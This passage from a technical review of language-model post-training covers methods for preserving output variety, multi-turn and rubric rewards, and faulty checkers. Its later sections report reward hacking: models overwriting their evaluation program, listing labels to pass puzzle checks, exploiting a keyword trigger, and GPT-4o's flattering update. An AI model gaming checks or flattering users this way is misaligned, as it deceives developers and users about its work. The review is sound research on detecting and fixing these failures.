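Prompting doesn't always restore the lost variety. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default and became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. For DPO and RLHF, weaker KL penalties made this worse.

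In most cases where an instruction failed, the model also could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning on identifying the views restored much of the lost ability but mostly left the default preference in place. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so their results show what can happen under strong pressure but don't measure how far it has happened in released models.

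### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Several groups have tried to change the objective. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) observe that a verifiable reward defines a likelihood, which is the model's probability $p$ of answering a given prompt correctly. Ordinary reward training maximises the average of $p$ over the prompts. Likelihood training, with correctness as the outcome to predict, would instead maximise the average of $\log p$.

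A standard series links the two objectives:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which equals $1 - \text{pass@}k$. Taking gradients therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Pass@1 is $p$, so ordinary reward training keeps only the first term of this sum. The later terms reward a model for solving a problem at least occasionally.

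Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, but one can stop after $T$ of them. The gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, so the first $T$ terms add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} (1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\, \nabla p.$$

With $T = 1$, the weight in front of $\nabla p$ is 1 for every prompt. As $T$ grows, it approaches $1/p$.

The method, MaxRL, needs only a small change to existing programs. The model makes $N$ attempts at a prompt, of which $K$ are correct. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the correct answers' log-probabilities and divides by $N$, whereas MaxRL divides by $K$. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate equals the gradient above with $T = N$. More attempts therefore bring the objective closer to likelihood, while in ordinary training they only make the estimate less noisy. In practice, the researchers also subtract a baseline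 and stop the series one term earlier, at $T = N - 1$.

The table compares the weights that different objectives give to prompts of different difficulty.

| Objective | Prompt with 1% success | 50% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL with 16 attempts | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO weights each prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This gives extra weight to hard prompts and also to prompts the model already solves almost every time. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the decline in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found.

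They tested the method in several settings:

- In a maze task with a million different training mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO, a policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other attempts, did with 128. MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.
- On GSM8K, they trained a model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook both after about 30 passes. Its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the training.
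- They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight cases, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO. It needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same chance of a correct answer.

Memorised answers may again have affected the Qwen results on one benchmark, MATH-500. The maze results, which show the largest advantage, cannot have this problem. MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1, so it does not directly apply to scores from a reward model.

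#### Why better pass@k is not the same as variety

MaxRL changes how much each prompt counts, but not how training treats different correct answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that its gradient for a single prompt has the same direction as in ordinary reward training. In the weekend example, 70% of replies earn the reward, so the likelihood objective multiplies the whole update by $1/0.7$, or 1.43, without favouring a rare specific reply over a common one.

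The method can still make a model less likely to get worse at hard problems as it improves on easier ones, because a likelihood objective gives a problem with a 2% success rate ten times the weight of one with a 20% success rate.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) directly measured variety among correct answers, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. On one task, MaxRL ended with a score of 0.001, meaning its correct answers to the same prompt were almost identical, while a modified method called Re:Max ended at 0.138. On a second task, MaxRL scored 0.055 and Re:Max 0.353, but on a third, MaxRL did slightly better (0.384 against 0.348). On the fourth, MaxRL gave no correct answers in 4,096 attempts at the end of training. Each comparison used one training run per method, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

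### Rewarding different answers to the same prompt

Preserving variety within a prompt requires an objective that treats common and rare answers differently. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by correcting the reward for the starting model's preferences. They choose a threshold for what counts as a good output, and take as an anchor $z$ the good output that the starting model finds most likely. Every other good output $y$ then gets the reward

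$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{P_0(z)}{P_0(y)}.$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives $P_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = P_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which is the same for every good output, so all good outputs should end up equally likely. With $\beta = 0.02$, an output that starts 15 times less likely than the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.054. When the task was to produce 1 or 2, many runs with this reward produced both numbers about equally often.

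The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on user conversations, then tested it on creative prompts. The better of their two versions produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of reply, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the starting model. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But its semantic variety was 0.193, the same as GRPO's and below the starting model's 0.220. The method also depends heavily on the threshold, because a bad reply that the reward model wrongly scores above it gets as large a share of the target as a good one.

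#### Inverse-probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead divide an outcome's reward by its probability, which they estimate by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. Suppose a model produces 16 correct answers, 12 of them A and 4 of them B. Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from this group. With inverse-probability scaling, each A gets a reward of $1/0.75$, or 1.33, and each B gets $1/0.25$, or 4. After GRPO's usual normalisation, their weights are −0.58 and +1.73, so training moves probability from A to B. In theory, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

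On reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions, the method found far more of them than GRPO did, with recovery rates of 44% against 16% on one set, 90% against 32% on another, and 61% against 10% on a third. Sinha and colleagues also report large gains in molecular design over REINVENT, a program by Olivecrona and colleagues. On one of the two design tasks, REINVENT failed to find 100 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations of the reward. But GX-Chen and colleagues, who adapted the same reward from the same earlier study, report that REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations. Some of the apparent advantage may therefore come from REINVENT performing poorly in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

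Sinha and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, where counting repeated outputs would be difficult. If all 16 sampled stories are worded differently, each has a frequency of one in 16, so scaling by frequency changes nothing. A developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same.

#### Mode-conditioned training

*Forty Shades of Blue* measures how far apart the replies are in meaning instead of counting. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with an added instruction that gives it a numbered role but no description, such as "You are role 1." Each reply earns a quality reward from a reward model. If its quality passes a threshold, it also earns a bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five replies. The threshold depends on five replies that the starting model gave to the same prompt. Training also penalizes excessive length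 and switching languages, since both are easy ways to make replies appear different.

After training, a user can request several roles to get varied replies, or leave out the role to get an ordinary reply. When asked for a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades in 100 replies, more than twice as many as before. The table shows the results on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers.

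| Version of Qwen3-8B | Semantic variety | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without reasoning | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| Mode-conditioned, without reasoning | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| Mode-conditioned, with reasoning | 0.800 | 3.39 |

Both variety and quality improved without reasoning, but with reasoning, variety more than tripled while quality fell well below the starting model's. The method did little to increase variety in a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers. Semantic variety is close to what the training rewards, so it is not a fully independent test. However, results on NoveltyBench also improved when measured with a separate classifier for whether replies differed.

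Comparisons with simpler versions suggest that both parts of the reward matter. Role instructions without training produced much less variety. Rewarding only variety produced the most variety, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

The example of the well-received book shows what these scores can miss. After training, the six roles recommended five new titles and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. But the new titles included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which suggests that the model had learned another narrow pattern. Some of the new titles also fit the request, for a book that often appears in lists of the best books, less well than the original answer.

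#### Choosing the content before the wording

Another way to preserve variety is to have the model generate a plan before the text. Springer and colleagues add short descriptions of topic, genre and characters to the documents used in the first, large round of training, so that the model learns to write a description first. During fine-tuning, the loss excludes the descriptions, so the model learns how to write from the examples but keeps its earlier, wider range of subjects. In the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. Unlike the reward-based remedies, the method requires changes to the first round of training, so a developer cannot simply apply it to a finished model.

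*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list several plausible answers in one output. On medical and general questions, this method covered more of the correct answers and used fewer tokens than repeated sampling. Models trained to give a single answer were more accurate when only the first answer counted. The study did not test creative writing.

On questions where people disagree, a developer may want a particular balance of views rather than as much variety as possible. Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer specify how often each view should appear, and uses a language model to classify replies by view. Training then maximises reward while keeping the proportions close to the target. In theory, this changes only the balance between views and leaves the replies within each view in the same proportions as under ordinary RLHF, so those replies can still be just as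 repetitive.

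## Rewards for long conversations and open-ended tasks, 2025 to 2026

A request such as "Help me write a blog post about learning a language" has no answer key, and the best first reply may be a question. In 2016 Li and colleagues tried to reward a chatbot for the conversation its replies led to, but they had to write the reward as a formula and use a second copy of the chatbot as the user. By 2025 language models could play the user and grade the result. This made rewards for whole conversations practical, but it also gave the models being trained new ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

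### CollabLLM

RLHF normally scores each reply on its own. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes assistants answer too soon. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary Llama model writes the code at once and adds steps the user never asked for, such as deleting common words. The user objects, but the final code is still wrong. Their trained model asks about the user's preferences first, and its code passes all the tests.

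Suppose a reply $m$ follows the conversation $c$, and the user has a goal $g$. The reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid c, m)}\big[R(c, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is the rest of the conversation and $R$ scores the conversation as a whole. Wu and colleagues estimate this by simulation:

1. The assistant writes alternative replies at the same point in a conversation.
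2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, knowing the goal, and continues each version of the conversation with the assistant for a few turns.
3. A program extracts the final document, code or answer and scores it against a reference. It adds a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and subtracts up to 1 for length.
4. The average score over the simulated continuations becomes the reward for the reply, and DPO or PPO trains the assistant on it.

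For the request about the text file, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply with code to the reply that asked a question. A reward for task success alone gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained none. A reward that took the next two or three turns into account scored the question much higher.

The table shows results with simulated users for Llama 3.1 8B. Interactivity is a language model's rating of the document conversations.

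| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Working code | Correct maths answers | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Interactivity rose most, but the reward already included a rating of engagement, so this is weak evidence of a better assistant. Performance on the tasks themselves improved modestly. The DPO model also learned, in part, to ask more questions in general. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

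The user study is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers each write a short text with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of the trained model's users rated their document as very good, against 39% for the original model. These people took part in the conversations they judged, whereas the judges in 2016 only read conversations. Some participants still complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

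### Simulated users who are too polite

A language model told to play a user tends to write clearer, more cooperative messages than real people often do. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. Some simulators were role-playing models, and another was trained with supervised fine-tuning on messages that real people wrote to ChatGPT. Two language models scored each finished conversation.

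The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, on a benchmark of real requests and in a study with 283 participants.

| Simulated user during training | Benchmark | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | |
| Role-playing model with assigned personas | 61.3% | |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

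Training with the plain role-playing model therefore raised the assistant's reward without making it more useful to real people. A larger role-playing model did not help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned one did, raising the benchmark figure to 75.0%. Likelihood training is well suited to simulating users because developers want the simulated users to imitate people faithfully, including their dull and confusing messages.

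Suh and colleagues also tested each trained assistant with both simulators. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 out of 100 with that model and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did about as well with the role-playing model (88.7) and better with the fine-tuned one (82.5).

These results are in tension with those of CollabLLM, whose simulated users were also role-playing models. Suh and colleagues followed CollabLLM's user-study protocol, but they used a smaller assistant, gave one reward per conversation instead of one per reply, and asked people to compare two assistants side by side. Any of these changes could explain the difference in results.

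A simulated user can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each message. People seldom state such assessments openly, and about 85% of users' follow-up messages in the recorded conversations used for the paper contained neither criticism nor praise. Naous and colleagues report that training an assistant on the simulator's ratings worked about as well as using separate judges, with less than half the computation. The ratings used to train the simulators came from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they are partly guesses about what users thought.

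### Crediting one turn among many

CollabLLM estimates the value of a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue, which takes a lot of computation. Most training on long tasks runs each attempt once and gives all its steps the same credit. If an assistant makes 37 useful searches and then misreads a page, training discourages the searches along with the mistake. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *EIBench* (2026) describes the same problem in emotional conversations, where a final score can't show which turn comforted the user and which one hurt. It therefore rewards each turn by the change in the simulated user's state.

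Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked on assistants that search for an answer over dozens of steps. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and measure how probable it finds the correct answer after each search or page. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after $k$ steps, plus a small constant. Step $k+1$ then earns

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

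Suppose $d$ starts at 4 and goes to 2, 2 and 3 over three steps. The credits are 0.69 for the useful step, 0 for the redundant one and −0.41 for the misleading one. Their sum, $\log(4/3)$ or 0.29, depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so extra steps can't raise it. In practice, each step also gets part of the credit for the next two, because a search often helps only once the assistant opens a result. Training adds this credit to the ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

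| Average over four search benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Final answer plus credit per step | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The plain reward for the final answer still produced about three quarters of the total gain. Weighting the step credits too heavily lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 35.6 to 31.1, though Tao and colleagues ran each variant only once. The method also requires a short, known answer, which conversations rarely have.

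#### A case where step credit did harm

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order. They trained every version on the same recorded attempts and varied only the reward and how training assigned it to the turns. The scores below measure performance on new tasks after one round of updates.

| Reward and division of credit | Score |
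|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Choosing which turns to credit by their progress did no better than choosing them at random, and both did worse than giving every turn the full credit. In a separate test with equal total credit, scores also rose as the credit covered more of the necessary steps. The automatic check measures progress only by changes to a database. In 98% of attempts, one turn near the end accounted for all the measured progress, although success required a chain of five to eight actions. An assistant must look up an order before exchanging it, but the lookup earned no credit because it didn't change the database.

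The two studies are compatible. Tao and colleagues' measure responds to a lookup because the information makes the answer more probable. They also add step credit to an outcome reward that covers every turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys many other ways of assigning credit to turns. Zhou and colleagues' random-turn control would be a sensible test for all these methods, much as a constant reward is for BLEU.

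### Rubrics

Many open-ended tasks have no checkable result even at the end. For these, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a language model that grades each reply against it. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had stronger language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, mostly with a reference answer to work from. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating.

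Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same pool of medical conversations. They scored the resulting models on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Reward: overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
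| Reward: rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reward: rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Reward: rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The three rubric rows use the single-rating version. Showing the grader a good answer could also produce more than half of the rubrics' advantage over a plain rating. The test uses rubrics too, so it favours models trained to satisfy them. In a separate experiment, rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, which are graded without rubrics.

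#### What graders get wrong

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% on both.

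These rates come from replies written before training. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at criteria for which a model had just begun to earn credit during training, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical replies, errors became more common as training went on, and the share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited replies that met only part of a criterion, read in claims the replies did not contain, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

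A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with that grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and it is much harder to list everything a reply should leave out.

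#### Criteria that compensate for each other

Adding up the criteria can also give a reply that misses the essential criterion a higher score than one that meets it. Suppose a medical rubric has one essential criterion with a weight of 1, which may be telling someone to call an ambulance, and two important and two optional criteria with a combined weight of 2. A reply that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.33, and one that meets all the others scores 0.67.

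*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-4B. It scored coverage on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

| Medical training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

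The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone did not explain the problem. The method in the last row groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets all its criteria. Certain conditions, such as delaying urgent care, cancel that credit. This method recovered part of the loss, but the untrained model still did much better on appropriateness.

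Supervised fine-tuning on example answers avoided the loss and raised appropriateness above the untrained model's level. It scored about as well on HealthBench as the grouped rubric (35.1 against 34.7). This reverses the ranking in Gunjal and colleagues' table. The two studies used different models and example answers, so the quality of the examples may well have determined which method scored higher.

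### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Direct approval from users can serve as a reward without a grader, but it has its own bias. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

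The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. When a developer adds up several rewards, each new one reduces the relative weight of the others. Users sometimes approve of agreeable replies, so the new reward probably pushed the model towards them. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

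The tests before release mostly looked good. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model, but such trials also measure approval, so they were unlikely to expose a model that won approval by flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no test for flattery at that stage and has since said it would add one. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given after one reply can't measure such changes, and Wu and colleagues make the same objection to ordinary RLHF.

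### When a faulty checker only slows learning

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, and language models acting as judges usually err by accepting bad answers. Some judges approved a reply containing only a colon.

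Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for an answer whose true reward is $r^*$ is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse.

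Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

Errors are far more dangerous when they depend on something the model can control. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A weak model may also never produce the trigger by chance, and so never learn an exploit that a stronger model finds.

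#### Passing the test without solving the task

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues with logic puzzles. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for those examples. Reward-trained models learned to list the labels one by one, which passes the check without stating any rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. During training, the measured reward and the true reward diverged after about 250 updates.

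In another experiment, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems legitimately. But in a similar setting, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Faulty unit tests for simple Python problems raised the training reward without lowering true accuracy, apparently because the models found no reliable way to exploit them.

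### Better checks, more judges and monitoring

Fixes for particular exploits have worked well, so developers can argue that these are ordinary bugs they can find and fix. A stricter checker in the logic puzzles kept the measured reward close to the true one. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the graders for a set of tool-using tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. In another study, training a judge on the meaningless replies it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found replies that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

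Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. Adding rewards also does not always make a system safer, as the GPT-4o update showed. More rewards help when each penalises a failure the others miss, as the failure conditions in the grouped rubrics do.

Developers can use monitoring to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. If this gap is shrinking, that suggests the model is still learning the rubric's criteria. With the weak graders, the gap stopped shrinking roughly when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This method needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal a fault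 in the rubric. A language model used to detect cheating in coding attempts did poorly on subtler exploits, even when it could compare ten attempts at once.

Regular access to a trustworthy check works better but takes more resources. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker for every second update prevented collapse, but the models kept producing the trigger. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Developers can therefore contain known exploits, but there is little evidence that any current method stops new ones.

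### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks drawing apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that AI is improving faster on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. The difficulties with rubrics make this plausible, since rewards for correct answers produced very large gains in mathematics, while rubric training made medical advice worse by the physicians' criteria.

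However, rewards have improved some open-ended work. Suh and colleagues' better simulated user helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, and made no significant difference to mathematics or coding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two language models compare replies from before and after ordinary rubric training, without showing them a rubric. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge chose the reply from before training.

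| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing, so not all open-ended tasks suffer. In science, one judge found that training nearly always helped and the other that it nearly always hurt. Because the judges can disagree this much, their scores can't establish how fast open-ended work is improving or how that progress compares with mathematics. Scores on verifiable tasks can mislead too. Gupta and Joshi report that adding many more tests to a popular programming benchmark lowered models' success rates by up to 19% to 29%, so part of the apparent lead in coding came from tests that were too easy.
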